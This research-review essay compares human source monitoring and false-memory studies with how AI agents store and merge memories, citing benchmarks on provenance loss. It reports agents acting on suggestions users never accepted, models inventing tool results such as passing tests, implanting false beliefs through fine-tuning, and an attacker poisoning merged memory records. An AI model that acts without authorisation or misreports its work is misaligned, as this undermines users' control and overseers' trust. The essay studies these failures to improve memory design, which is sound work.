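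### Agents that train on their own histories

None of these experiments trained an agent on its own history, but they suggest a risk in doing so. A log might contain the rumour that Alice is an admin, followed by a note that nobody had verified it. Fine-tuning on that log could teach the model the claim but not that it was unverified.

A single remark is unlikely to have this effect. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact. But an agent that loads the same stored record in every session produces many logs containing it, and repeating a smaller set of documents also worked well for plausible facts.

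If the record stays in the prompt and the model is trained to predict only the agent's replies in the log, it can use the record without having to memorise it. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts took hold less well when they trained only on the assistant's side of a chat. Training only on replies gives partial protection, because the replies may themselves state the claim.

An agent's failed attempts may also be unsafe to train on, even if developers mark them as failures. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved harmfully, each starting with a warning not to respond that way. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, adopted the behaviour about as often as it did when trained without the warnings, though not every model did.

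Developers can rewrite a known falsehood as a direct denial, such as "Alice is not an admin", but they can't do this with a rumour that might be true. They could write "Alice is probably an admin", but the existing results don't show whether the doubt would survive training. Those results cover denials inside the sentence, which worked, and uncertainty labels outside it, which failed, but not uncertainty inside the sentence. Until someone tests this wording, it is safer to leave unverified claims out of the training data and keep them as text with their sources.

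Text in a prompt has its own weaknesses. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models could barely distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that partly succeeded in making models treat facts stated in the prompt as if they had learned them in training. But developers can correct or delete a text record, and they can retrain from an earlier version of the model if they have kept the original logs and know which ones contained the claim.

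## Mistaking one's own inferences for observations

Gossip and false documents reach an agent from outside, but an agent also produces claims of its own when it suggests a plan, guesses what a user wants or sums up its work. It may later store such a claim as something it observed or something the user decided. People make similar mistakes, as when a man is sure that he locked the front door but only thought about locking it. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the part of source monitoring that lets people tell what they perceived from what they imagined, inferred or dreamed.

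### How people tell perception from imagination

*Reality Monitoring* (1981), by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, set out the standard model, in which memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. A man who remembers the cold key and a dog barking across the street is more likely to have locked his door than one who remembers only reminding himself to do it.

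The two kinds of memory overlap, so the model predicts that people with vivid imaginations will make more mistakes, because what they imagine contains more sensory detail. Johnson, Raye and two colleagues had already found this in an experiment published in 1979. Participants saw pictures and imagined them, then estimated how often they had seen each one. The more often they had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, and the error was larger among people who were good at forming mental images.

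Effortless thoughts should also be easy to mistake for observations, because they leave little trace of mental work. Someone who spent ten minutes reaching a conclusion can easily recognise it as their own, but an inference that comes to mind while they watch an event can later seem like part of the event.

### Imagining an event

In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues asked 38 people how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, the participants imagined some of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with their hand, and then rated all 40 again. Among those who had first thought the broken window unlikely, 24% of the people who imagined it rated it more likely the second time, compared with 12% of those who didn't.

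The 12% matters as a comparison because ratings near the bottom of a scale have little room to fall, so some will rise whatever people do in between. The remaining difference comes from only a few people, and imagining the accident may have reminded some of them of a real one.

Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided that last problem in 1998 by controlling what participants did. In the first session, participants heard descriptions of small actions, such as breaking a toothpick. They performed some, imagined others and only heard about the rest. In a later session they imagined actions up to five times each. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say wrongly that they had performed it in the first session. This happened even with actions they hadn't heard about in that session.

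### Words that were never on the list

People can also form a false memory without trying to imagine anything. In 1995 Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a procedure that James Deese had published in 1959. Participants hear a list of words that bring *sleep* to mind, such as *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream*, but *sleep* itself isn't on the list.

In one experiment, participants heard many lists of 15 words. After half of the lists they wrote down the words they could recall, and after the other half they did arithmetic. Later they judged whether they had heard each of a series of words:

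| Word in the test | Judged "heard" after recalling the list | Judged "heard" after arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word from the list | 79% | 65% |
| Missing word | 81% | 72% |

When participants hadn't heard the related list, they accepted only 16% of the missing words. After recalling a list, they said they specifically remembered hearing the missing word 58% of the time, about as often as for words they had heard (57%).

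Johnson and Raye's model can explain why people remember hearing *sleep* when it was not on the list. Hearing *bed* and *tired* makes them think of *sleep* without effort, so at the test they have few clues that the word came from their own thoughts. Deese had found that a list produced the error more often if its words more readily brought the missing word to mind (correlation 0.87).

The table also suggests that writing a false memory down can strengthen it. Participants often included the missing word when they recalled a list, and they could later remember having written it. Similarly, an agent that writes an inference into its notes and reads it the next day may mistake it for an observation.

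### Details added after an event

Questions can lead people to infer things that they later remember seeing. In 1974 Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into each other" and asked others the same question with "hit" instead of "smashed into". A week later, they asked whether the students had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of students who hadn't answered a question about speed. Nobody had mentioned glass before then, so the students must have inferred it from the idea of a violent crash.

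Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns suggested a wrong detail more directly in 1978. Participants saw slides of a car at a road sign, then answered a question that named either the right sign or a wrong one, such as a yield sign instead of a stop sign. They then had to choose the slide they had seen. Those who had read the right name chose correctly 75% of the time and the others 41%, a drop in accuracy known as the misinformation effect.

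Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out in 1985 that a score below 50% doesn't show that the question erased the original memory. Suppose half of the participants remember the stop sign. If the rest guess, 75% of all participants will answer correctly. But if a question has mentioned a yield sign, the rest may all choose that sign, and the score falls to 50% although nobody has lost a memory. It falls further if some people remember both signs but trust the question more than their own memory.

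McCloskey and Zaragoza had participants choose between the original item and a new one that no question had mentioned. Over six experiments, misled participants chose correctly 72% of the time and the others 75%, so the misinformation had done little damage to the original memory. People's errors came mostly from how they handled two conflicting pieces of information, which is why asking them where they learned a detail can reduce those errors.

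In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy measured cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. They had small groups take turns naming examples of categories such as sports. Participants later tried to recall their own answers and to think of new ones. Depending on the task, roughly 3% to 9% of these answers repeated what someone else in the group had said.

### What an agent makes up

An agent produces several kinds of text that play a role similar to that of mental images in people. It makes suggestions that the user may never answer. It draws inferences about the user, as when *MemGuard*'s example system recorded an anxiety disorder that nobody had reported. Some agents also write reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from recent events. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues stored simulated characters' reflections in the same memory as their observations, where later reflections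 could build on them. A model also sometimes invents the result of a tool it never ran, for example by writing that a program passed its tests.

The role tags in the conversation log should make it easier for an agent than for a person to tell inferences from observations, but rewriting can remove the tags. Saving text to a file and reading it back can also hide who wrote it. If an agent writes a guess in a file and opens the file the next day, the guess comes back as tool output. The tag correctly identifies the file-reading tool as the sender but doesn't show that the agent wrote the guess.

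### Telling its own words from the user's

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* used word-pair experiments to measure how well six Gemma and Llama models could identify their own words. When asked straight after each pair, the models recognised every word they had produced. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly attributed 76.3% of the user's words but only 38.5% of their own.

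The models did worse than chance on their own words, since choosing at random would get half of them right. They had a strong tendency to answer "the user", giving that answer for 76.3% of the user's words and 61.5% of their own. As in Batchelder and Riefer's model, subtracting the second figure from the first removes the effect of guessing, which leaves a difference of only 14.8 percentage points.

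On average, feedback after each answer removed the bias but did not make the models better at telling the sources apart. With feedback, they attributed about 57% of the words from each source correctly. They answered "the user" for 56.5% of the user's words and 43.3% of their own, a difference of 13.2 points. The models differed widely, and one began to give the opposite answers under feedback.

People tested on the same kind of material also tend to think that someone else supplied a word they had imagined. But the task was harder for the models in one respect, because they had to write out the second word of every pair, including those the user supplied, so their own output contained all the words. The models were also fairly small by current standards. The result still matters for agent memory, because an agent that makes this error attributes its own words to the user.

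### Suggestions stored as decisions

AuthMem-Bench, the benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tracks claims from a conversation to an action, reports separate results for suggestions that the assistant made and the user neither accepted nor repeated. The table compares these with other claims that a memory system could mistake for the user's. The first two columns of figures cover the 49 combinations of models and memory-writing prompts. For the last two columns, the researchers gave seven models a finished memory record and counted how often the models took an action that only the user could authorise.

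| Claim and possible mistake | Kept in memory | Stored as the user's, or as fact | Acted on with the source removed | Acted on with the source in the wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant's suggestion taken for the user's decision | 27.4% | 13.0% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Outside suggestion taken for the user's preference | 15.8% | 3.3% | 48.3% | 19.4% |
| Option reported by a tool taken for the user's intention | 3.4% | 2.4% | 43.7% | 26.9% |
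| Third party's report taken for a fact about the user | 54.6% | 39.1% | 52.3% | 45.4% |

The models stored 13.0% of the assistant's suggestions as the user's decisions, which was 47.4% of the suggestions they kept. The remaining records still showed that the assistant had only made a suggestion. When the user had made the same choice directly, the models kept it 95.1% of the time, so they usually distinguished suggestions from decisions.

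The models rarely turned an option reported by a tool into an intention, mainly because they rarely stored such options. Of the 84 they did store, they got 59 wrong. The rate of this mistake was 25 percentage points higher when the prompt specified which passage to remember than when the same prompt left that instruction out.

The last two columns are more worrying. A record that attributes a suggestion to the assistant should stop an agent from acting as though the user had chosen it. Yet such wording reduced unauthorised actions only from 68.0% to 62.6% for the assistant's suggestions, compared with a drop from 48.3% to 19.4% for outside suggestions. The models may give too much weight to an assistant's advice, but the actions also differed. Those in the first row changed low-risk settings in a user's profile, which a model might reasonably treat as less serious. The models also carried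 out more of the authorised actions in that category than in any other.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the memories and acted on them, it carried out 5 of 50 suggestions the user had never accepted.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ignored suggestions in longer histories. In one of its 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user first. The user either accepts or moves on to another subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise should ask first.

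A more complete record of what the assistant had said made an agent more likely to act on it without permission. With a memory written by Mem0, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26% of the proposals that the user had ignored. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to the memory, without the user's response, the figure rose to 53%. With another memory system, MemOS, it rose from 34% to 46%.

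Chen and colleagues also counted how often an agent made the right choice in both versions of a scenario, so that an agent couldn't score well by always acting or always asking. Without memory, the Qwen agent got both versions right in 10% of scenarios, which can only be luck, because it couldn't tell the versions apart. It scored 13% with Mem0 and 14% with the entire conversation. LangMem did best, at 23%.

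The poor result with the entire conversation means that lost sources can't be the only problem. The agent could see the user's silence but mostly failed to use it. When the memory contained only the assistant's proposals, the score was 9%. Stating whether the user had accepted each one raised the score to 34%. Many errors remained, though some were unnecessary questions about things the user had accepted. Chen and colleagues tested four models, all small, inexpensive versions, and larger ones might do better.

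Neither benchmark covers reflections or invented tool results. An invented result could be harder to catch than a suggestion, because it lacks wording such as "would you like me to" that shows a suggestion is only an offer.

### Ten nights of rewriting

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested what an agent does with false details when it rewrites its memory. The experiment was based on Erik Hoel's 2021 proposal that dreams distort the day's events so that the brain doesn't learn them too exactly, much as engineers add noise to training data to help a neural network handle new cases. If the same applies to agents, one that consolidates distorted conversations should do better on new tasks.

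The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and went through ten simulated days, each with about 100,000 words of conversation. Every night the model read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then wrote changes to the memory, which had a size limit. The next morning the agent had only the memory.

In most conditions, Zou altered between 5% and 40% of the messages before each night's rewrite. In some runs, Zou used plausible wrong details, such as changing a question about which US state produces the most peaches to one about cherries. A message in these runs could also be replaced with one that the same speaker had sent on an earlier day. In other runs, Zou replaced half of the selected messages with random text from *Moby-Dick* and scattered such text through the rest.

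After the tenth night, the agent answered 84 questions about what users had said. The table shows the average share of correct answers over three different conversation histories:

| Messages altered | With plausible wrong details | With random text |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Random text made no consistent difference, even though at the 40% level it affected slightly more of the messages that contained an answer than the wrong details did. The model had recognised the random text. In one run at that level, Zou found 112 notes in the memory marking material as corrupted, and no text from *Moby-Dick*. The instructions had not mentioned corruption. A run with wrong details in 40% of messages produced only one such note.

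The rewriting caused much of the loss in accuracy. Zou asked each question in the evening, when the agent could still see that day's transcript, and again the next morning. Overnight, accuracy fell by 8 points with an unaltered transcript, 14 points with random text at the highest level, and 21 points with wrong details at that level.

Many answers appeared in more than one message, so the agent often had a correct copy as well as an altered one. In these cases, it answered 79% of questions correctly when the altered copies contained random text but only 40% when they contained wrong details, compared with 75% without corruption. Plausible errors therefore often replaced correct statements that the agent had read in the same transcript.

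Some of these errors were hard to avoid. If one message says peaches and another says cherries, nothing in the text shows which is right. The model was also instructed to keep the newer version when something had changed, so it may have treated some contradictions as updates. A careful note-taker would have recorded the conflict, even when they couldn't tell which version was right.

Claude Opus 5.5 had also written the invented details, in response to a separate request. In the one run for which Zou counted the notes, it almost never marked these details as false when reading the transcript. This suggests that an agent can't assume a false detail will look strange to it just because the same model made it up. It isn't quite a test of whether a model can recognise its own inventions, since the transcript attributed them to the user and the assistant.

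The distorted transcripts didn't help with new tasks either. Each history contained 12 facts about the user that should have changed how the agent helped, such as never having more than about 15 minutes at a time. With unaltered transcripts, the agent acted on 64% of these facts in tasks like those in the original conversations and on 53% in tasks of a different kind. With distorted ones, it acted on 53% to 64% and 36% to 44%, respectively. The experiment used only three histories and one model, so it could have missed a small benefit.

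### Missing words in language models

Language models show a much weaker version of the error that Roediger and McDermott found. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists, containing 120 words. It recognised every word it had studied, but it also accepted as studied 11.4% of the associated words missing from the lists, compared with 5.3% of other words that weren't on them. The association therefore added only about 6 percentage points. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every missing associated word.

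de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used 12 lists with which people had wrongly recognised about 70% of the missing words. Gemma2's 9-billion-parameter version accepted 20.2%, but the 27-billion version accepted none. The larger Llama and Qwen models accepted 1.1% and none. A smaller Qwen model accepted 31.7%, but it also accepted 32.8% of unrelated words, so association wasn't the cause.

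Zou's agent did not accept a missing word in any condition. Zou had written new lists because in early trials the model could name the missing words from the well-known lists. The models in the other two studies may also have recognised the experiment, which makes their results harder to interpret.

GPT-4.1 made far more mistakes when Cao and colleagues recombined things it had studied. The model read statements that placed objects in locations, then judged both real pairs and new combinations of the same objects and locations. When each object had one location, it accepted 16.9% of the new combinations. When each object had 20 locations, it accepted 52.5%, although it still recognised 98.8% of the real pairs. So a model can make false associations even with the full record in its context, at least when the record contains many similar entries. Mixing up who said what in a long conversation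 would be an error of this kind.

### Why plausible errors get through

People also reject misinformation that is obviously wrong. In 1979 Loftus showed participants slides of a thief stealing a bright red wallet. Nearly all of them noticed the colour, and they rarely accepted a later description that called the wallet brown. The *Moby-Dick* passages were at least as easy for Claude Opus 5.5 to spot. A plausible detail, such as a yield sign at a junction or cherries in a question about fruit, gives people and models no reason for suspicion.

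But the wrong detail does more lasting harm to the agent. McCloskey and Zaragoza's participants mostly kept their memory of the original item, and a different question could bring it out. Zou's agent could not recover the original detail if the rewritten record contained only the wrong one.

The missing words depend on a different process. A person who hears *bed*, *tired* and *dream* thinks of *sleep* and may later remember hearing it. Storing a list as text doesn't add related words to it. According to Zou, the agent scored perfectly because it can't read back a word that nobody wrote in its memory.

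This protection lasts only as long as the system stores the list itself. Zou's size limit never removed a whole record, and the agent recalled at least 93% of a separate ordered list in every run that Zou could score. A stricter limit might leave only a note that the user had read out some words about bedtime. An agent guessing from that note whether *sleep* was on the list would have good reason to say yes, which is how fuzzy-trace theory explains the same mistake in people.

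## Repeated and merged reports that look like independent support

Suppose the tabloid reader hears about the film star's wedding again from her hairdresser, and a week later from a neighbour, both of whom read it in the same tabloid. She has come across the story three times, but all three accounts come from one reporter. If she forgets where the other two got it, or never asks, she will seem to have three independent sources.

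### What a copy is worth

Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and a report of it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. Three such reports from people who checked independently raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), or about 96%, but three copies of one report leave them at 3 to 1. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will expect one in 28 such claims to be false, when one in four of them is false.

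Often nobody knows whether a second source copied the first, and a fair chance of copying can remove most of the second report's value as evidence. Suppose a source makes the report 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A second source copies the first half the time and otherwise checks for itself. Once the first has made the report, the chance that the second agrees is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. If the odds start out even, the first report raises them to 3 to 1. The second multiplies them by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which raises them to 4 to 1. If the second source had always checked for itself, they would have risen to 9 to 1.

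### Familiar statements seem truer

Repetition can also raise belief when people don't count the reports. In 1992 Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci ran four experiments that paired statements with sources. Participants knew that some sources gave true statements and others gave false ones. They later judged the truth of old and new statements.

Remembering the source should make people reject a statement from a false source. Familiarity pushes the other way. If *r* is the chance of remembering the source, and *f* is the chance that a person who doesn't remember it accepts the statement because it feels familiar, then

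P("true" | true source) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*

P("true" | false source) = (1 − *r*)*f*.

Suppose, using invented values, that people remember the sources of 30% of the statements they have heard (*r* = 0.3) and accept 70% of the rest because they feel familiar (*f* = 0.7). They then accept 79% of the statements from true sources and 49% of those from false ones. If they accept 40% of new statements, they believe statements from false sources more often than statements they have never heard. The effect would reverse if they remembered more than about 43% of the sources. Begg and colleagues likewise found that people rated the false statements truer than new ones unless the sources were especially memorable. Making deliberate recollection harder to use reduced its influence without changing that of familiarity.

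*Reading is believing* describes a similar result with one reliable and one unreliable source. Undergraduates judged statements from either source more valid after reading them several times, even when they learned beforehand that the source was unreliable. Repetition also improved their memory for the sources, but evidently not enough to cancel the effect.

### One voice taken for many

People also misjudge how many others hold an opinion. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners. All the comments favoured preserving open land. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners agreed.

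| What the students read | Estimated support |
|---|---:|
| One comment from one person | 56.9% |
| Three comments from one person | 66.0% |
| Three comments from three people | 72.2% |

Weaver and colleagues found that one person repeating a comment had 90% as much influence as three people, averaged over their studies. That figure is too high because it compares raw estimates, and a single comment already produced an estimate of 56.9%. Repetition by one person raised that estimate by 9.1 points and agreement among three people raised it by 15.3, so repetition had about 60% of the effect of real agreement.

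Forgetting can't be the whole cause, because the result held among the 137 students who correctly recalled how many people had spoken. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. Some saw it three times on the page, as if the mail program had duplicated it. Those students estimated support for the writer's view at 44.2%, compared with 38.3% among those who saw it once. The effect was the same among the 271 students who knew that they had read one person's words and whether they had seen identical copies. It's hard to see what they could have inferred about support from a software glitch.

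Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. Students who read three comments recognised related words, such as "tree", faster. But controlling for that speed reduced the standardised effect of repetition only from 0.17 to 0.14, so this measure of familiarity explains a small part of the effect.

Knowing the group's position helped students avoid this error. Repetition made no reliable difference when the writer belonged to the US Republican Party, whose position on abortion they knew. But this benefit may not last. In a test at Princeton, one student's repeated call for professional schools didn't raise estimates of student support at first, but after participants had spent five minutes on an unrelated article, it raised them from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. Weaver and colleagues think participants discounted the repetition at first and that this discounting wore off,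 much like the sleeper effect. However, comments from three different students also hardly raised the estimates before the delay, so participants may have been ignoring all the comments rather than discounting repetition in particular.

Reports from different people can still rest on a single source, and readers may not discount them for it. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident of growth than the third, and the second group was 13 points more confident than the third. The 2-point difference could easily be chance.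 Even readers who identified every source correctly showed the same pattern.

Journalists might check an expert's claims before citing them, so four articles citing the same expert could be better evidence than one. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check the claims. The gap between true and false agreement shrank to 1 point.

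A better defence of the readers is that four economists may all have used the same official statistics, which would make their agreement worth less than it looks. Saoirse Connor Desai's team tested a remedy that fits this idea. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence. Readers may therefore need to know what evidence each source looked at, as well as its name.

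### Support counts in agent memory

An agent can store several copies of a claim that a user made only once. A user passes on the rumour about Alice, the agent mentions it in a summary, and the next round of extraction stores it again from the summary. A search for Alice now returns several records with one origin. Merging them removes the duplicates, but a system that also counts the merged records may score the rumour as better supported because of the copies.

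*How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, a deployment report by a team at IBM, shows how such a score can go wrong. The team's agent writes one to three short lessons after each task. A model then merges lessons that give equivalent advice into guidelines and gives each guideline a "support" count, the number of lessons it came from. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, and 144 of those had a support of one.

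The first version of the counting code counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice. If a guideline merged lessons 12 and 40 but the model listed them as 12, 40 and 40, the code recorded a support of three instead of two. In one of the system's settings, the agent receives every guideline with a support of at least three, whatever the task, so this bug could make the agent permanently receive a guideline that only two lessons supported. An automated code reviewer found the bug before any person did. The merging code that silently dropped provenance fields had also dropped the support count, so later stages had nothing to rank by.

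The team's fix is a conservation rule, which requires total support after merging to equal the number of lessons that went in. For 290 lessons the total must be 290, and the double count above would give 291. Any lesson that the model fails to assign passes through unchanged. The test takes little work, and any system that counts its sources could use it.

A correct total doesn't make the lessons independent. The 290 lessons came from 147 task records, so many lessons share a record. The same model also did the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, and it can repeat one mistaken assumption in every task. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the five items on the first page and missed the rest. The developers reworded the guideline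 by hand, and they now say that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct.

A guideline with low support may still be useful. The 47 guidelines with a support of two or more raised the share of completed tasks from 79.8% to 85.7%, while all 191 raised it to 89.3%. The difference between the two sets is six tasks, barely above the five that the team treats as noise.

### Merged entries with five sources

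Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model to do the merging. Every few sessions, it reads the entries that an agent has recently written or used, can look up the session logs behind them, and writes a new set of entries to replace them. In training, the model is rewarded when an agent does well with the new entries, and rewarded further when hiding some of them makes the agent do worse. Hiding one of two duplicates does little harm, so duplicates add little to the reward. On a set of simulated science tasks, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time, against 34.1% for the best rival system, with a memory one-twelfth the size.

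Merging removes the copies that a reader might have mistaken for agreement. But the new entries most often cite five old ones, and that count is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The odds would be 243 to 1 if five sessions each established a claim independently, with reports as good as those in the odds example, but they are 3 to 1 if all five entries repeat one session's mistake. An engineer could count the distinct sessions using the entries' links to the session logs, but the agent that acts on the memory never retrieves those logs. A second round of merging would make a simple count even less reliable, because an entry that already combines five others would count as one.

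Merging can also hide disagreement. In one example from Ye and colleagues, old entries named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal. The model dropped both answers and wrote a rule to compare the animals available as options. The rule helped the agent solve a task it had failed with the old entries. But when two records conflict on a claim such as "Alice is an admin", a reader needs to know that they conflict.

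### Counting records or counting voices

Even when a memory keeps every source, the model that reads it has to identify which ones are independent. *What Counts as Evidence?*, the benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues exchanged sources' track records, also tests this. One part starts with a single report and changes it in three steps. First the report appears twice, then a second speaker passes on the same original record, and finally the second speaker's report rests on a separate record. The first three columns below show how much a model's choices changed at each step, in percentage points. The last column comes from another part of the benchmark, which varied independence together with the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence.

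| Language model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record | Independence in the combined test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 0.7 |

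A reader who counted only original records would have zeros in the first two columns and a large number in the third. GPT-5.4 comes close to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 is more like the students in Weaver and colleagues' study. The two kinds of copy together moved its choices by 27.0 points, as much as the separate record did. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved 23 points in the opposite direction when a report appeared twice, which is odd, since repeating a claim is no evidence against it.

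Source independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in one test but only 0.7 in the combined test. The most likely explanation is that the combined test also varied the sources' track records, which moved the model's choices by 94.3 points. With only two possible answers, that left almost no room for other factors to change its choices. This can't explain the results for Qwen3.8-27B, whose choices didn't depend on track records but still moved by 20.0 points in one test and 0.4 in the other. A single score for "sensitivity to independence" would therefore be misleading for either model.

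### What a merged record should inherit

Merging also requires a choice about trust. Suppose the personnel system records that Alice works in finance, there is gossip that she is an admin, and a model merges the two into "Alice is an admin in finance". The new record needs a trust level, but its two sources have different ones.

Giving the merged record the lowest trust level is safe for the gossip, but the agent can no longer rely on the record of Alice's department, as it could before the merge. Low trust also spreads with repeated merging. If one source in ten is weak and each merge combines five at random, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of merged records get the low level, and 93% do after a second round of such merges. If every memory ends up with the lowest trust, the agent must refuse legitimate requests as well as dangerous ones.

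Giving the merged entry the highest level keeps the department usable but labels the gossip as a personnel record. In the same example, about 41% of first-round merges would carry at least one weak claim under a strong label. An attacker could also easily exploit this by attaching a false claim to a true one and waiting for the system to merge them.

Each rule is right for a different kind of merge. If Alice works in finance according to both the personnel system and gossip, the highest level is correct, because the gossip doesn't make the personnel record any less reliable. If a model combines two claims to infer a third, such as that Alice may approve the finance team's requests, the lowest level is sensible, because the conclusion is no more reliable than its weakest premise.

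A system can apply the right rule only if it keeps a list of claims, each with its own sources. The list takes more space and gives up the single tidy sentence that merging was meant to produce. The reader also has to use the list, and some evidence suggests that models would. When Zhang and colleagues arranged the same facts by source and evidence instead of in prose, a separate record moved the choices of two Qwen models by a further 9.4 and 10.6 points. The list has to name the original source of each report as well as the speaker. Otherwise, the hairdresser and the neighbour would count as two more witnesses to the wedding.

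## Recording sources when a memory is written

A memory can list a source for each claim only if someone recorded the sources when the memory was written. People rarely write such lists, but what they pay attention to while learning something affects how well they can later say where they learned it.

### Attending to the speaker

In *Emotional Focus and Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Nolde and De Leonardis (1996) had adults listen to two people making statements, such as that Halloween is becoming a dangerous holiday. Some participants thought about how they themselves felt about each statement, and others about how the speaker felt. Those who focused on their own feelings later recognised the statements at least as well as the others, but were worse at saying who had made them. The disadvantage disappeared when participants thought about how they felt about the speaker, so focusing on their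 own feelings did not in itself cause the problem.

*How Focus at Encoding Affects Children's Source Monitoring* (Crawley, Newcombe and Bingman, 2010) added a comparison with ordinary listening. In the study, 150 children aged four and six watched a video of two women reading statements such as "I rode an elephant at the zoo". An experimenter paused the video to ask a question, which differed between groups. About 15 minutes later, the children heard the statements again, mixed with new ones. For each statement, they pointed to a picture of the woman who had read it, or to a blank picture if neither had.

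| Question during the video | Recognition score | Right speaker named |
|---|---:|---:|
| How does she feel about that? | 0.74 | 80% |
| How do you feel about that? | 0.84 | 56% |
| What colour is her shirt? (or hair) | 0.47 | 69% |
| What colour is your shirt? | 0.41 | 58% |
| Is the sound loud enough? (ordinary listening) | 0.61 | 68% |

The recognition score is the share of old statements that a child called old, minus the share of new ones. The last column covers only the old statements that the children recognised, and guessing would give 50%. If the children guessed evenly whenever they had forgotten the speaker, they remembered her for 60% of these statements after thinking about her feelings, 36% after ordinary listening, and 12% after thinking about their own feelings. The question about their own feelings thus reduced source memory by two-thirds compared with ordinary listening,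 yet a researcher who tested only memory for the statements would have picked it as the best of the five.

Paying attention to the speaker wasn't enough either. Children who answered questions about her shirt or hair named the right speaker about as often as ordinary listeners did, and they recognised fewer statements. In a second experiment, 90 other children heard "Can she really do that?", "Have you ever done that?", or only the question about the sound. The three groups named the right speaker 69%, 68% and 76% of the time, so neither question helped. Crawley and colleagues think a useful question makes a child consider the speaker and the statement together. They can't rule out that emotion has a special effect, because the only question that helped was about emotion.

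Distinctive sources also help source memory. In an earlier study that Crawley and colleagues describe, thinking about the speaker's feelings improved five-year-olds' source memory in every condition. It helped four-year-olds only when the two speakers were dissimilar and the children could both see and hear them.

Taking an active part in a conversation can draw attention away from the other person. In *Monitoring item and source information*, Jurica and Shimamura (1999) simulated a conversation with three faces on a computer screen. Participants were better at remembering questions they had answered than statements they had read, but worse at remembering which face the questions came from. Geghman and Multhaup (2004), in *How generation affects source memory*, point out that this procedure didn't test people on the answers they had produced, so the result concerns only memory for other people's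 questions.

### Joining the source to the content

People can also combine the content and its source into a single image or sentence. Endemann, Borella and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of foreign language and a word-color unitization strategy*, showed Italian speakers words on coloured squares, in Italian or German, which they were learning. At first the participants simply tried to memorise the pairs. Later they pictured each object in its colour and made up a sentence about it, for example that Luisa buys a new blue phone. They then had to tell the original pairs from pairs in which the word's colour had changed. Their score was the share of original pairs they accepted minus the share of altered pairs they accepted.

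| Participants and language | Without the strategy | With the strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Younger adults, Italian | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Older adults, Italian | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Younger adults, German | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Older adults, German | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The strategy always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But the younger adults had equal practice in both languages and gained 0.29 in Italian and only 0.05 in German, which suggests that the strategy itself caused much of the improvement. They also found it harder to make up sentences for German words.

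The study had only 17 older adults. *An examination of task factors that influence the associative memory deficit* also found that making a sentence or a combined image improved memory for pairs in both age groups. *Improving associative memory in younger and older adults with unitization* describes mixed results on whether joining two things into one unit helps older people.

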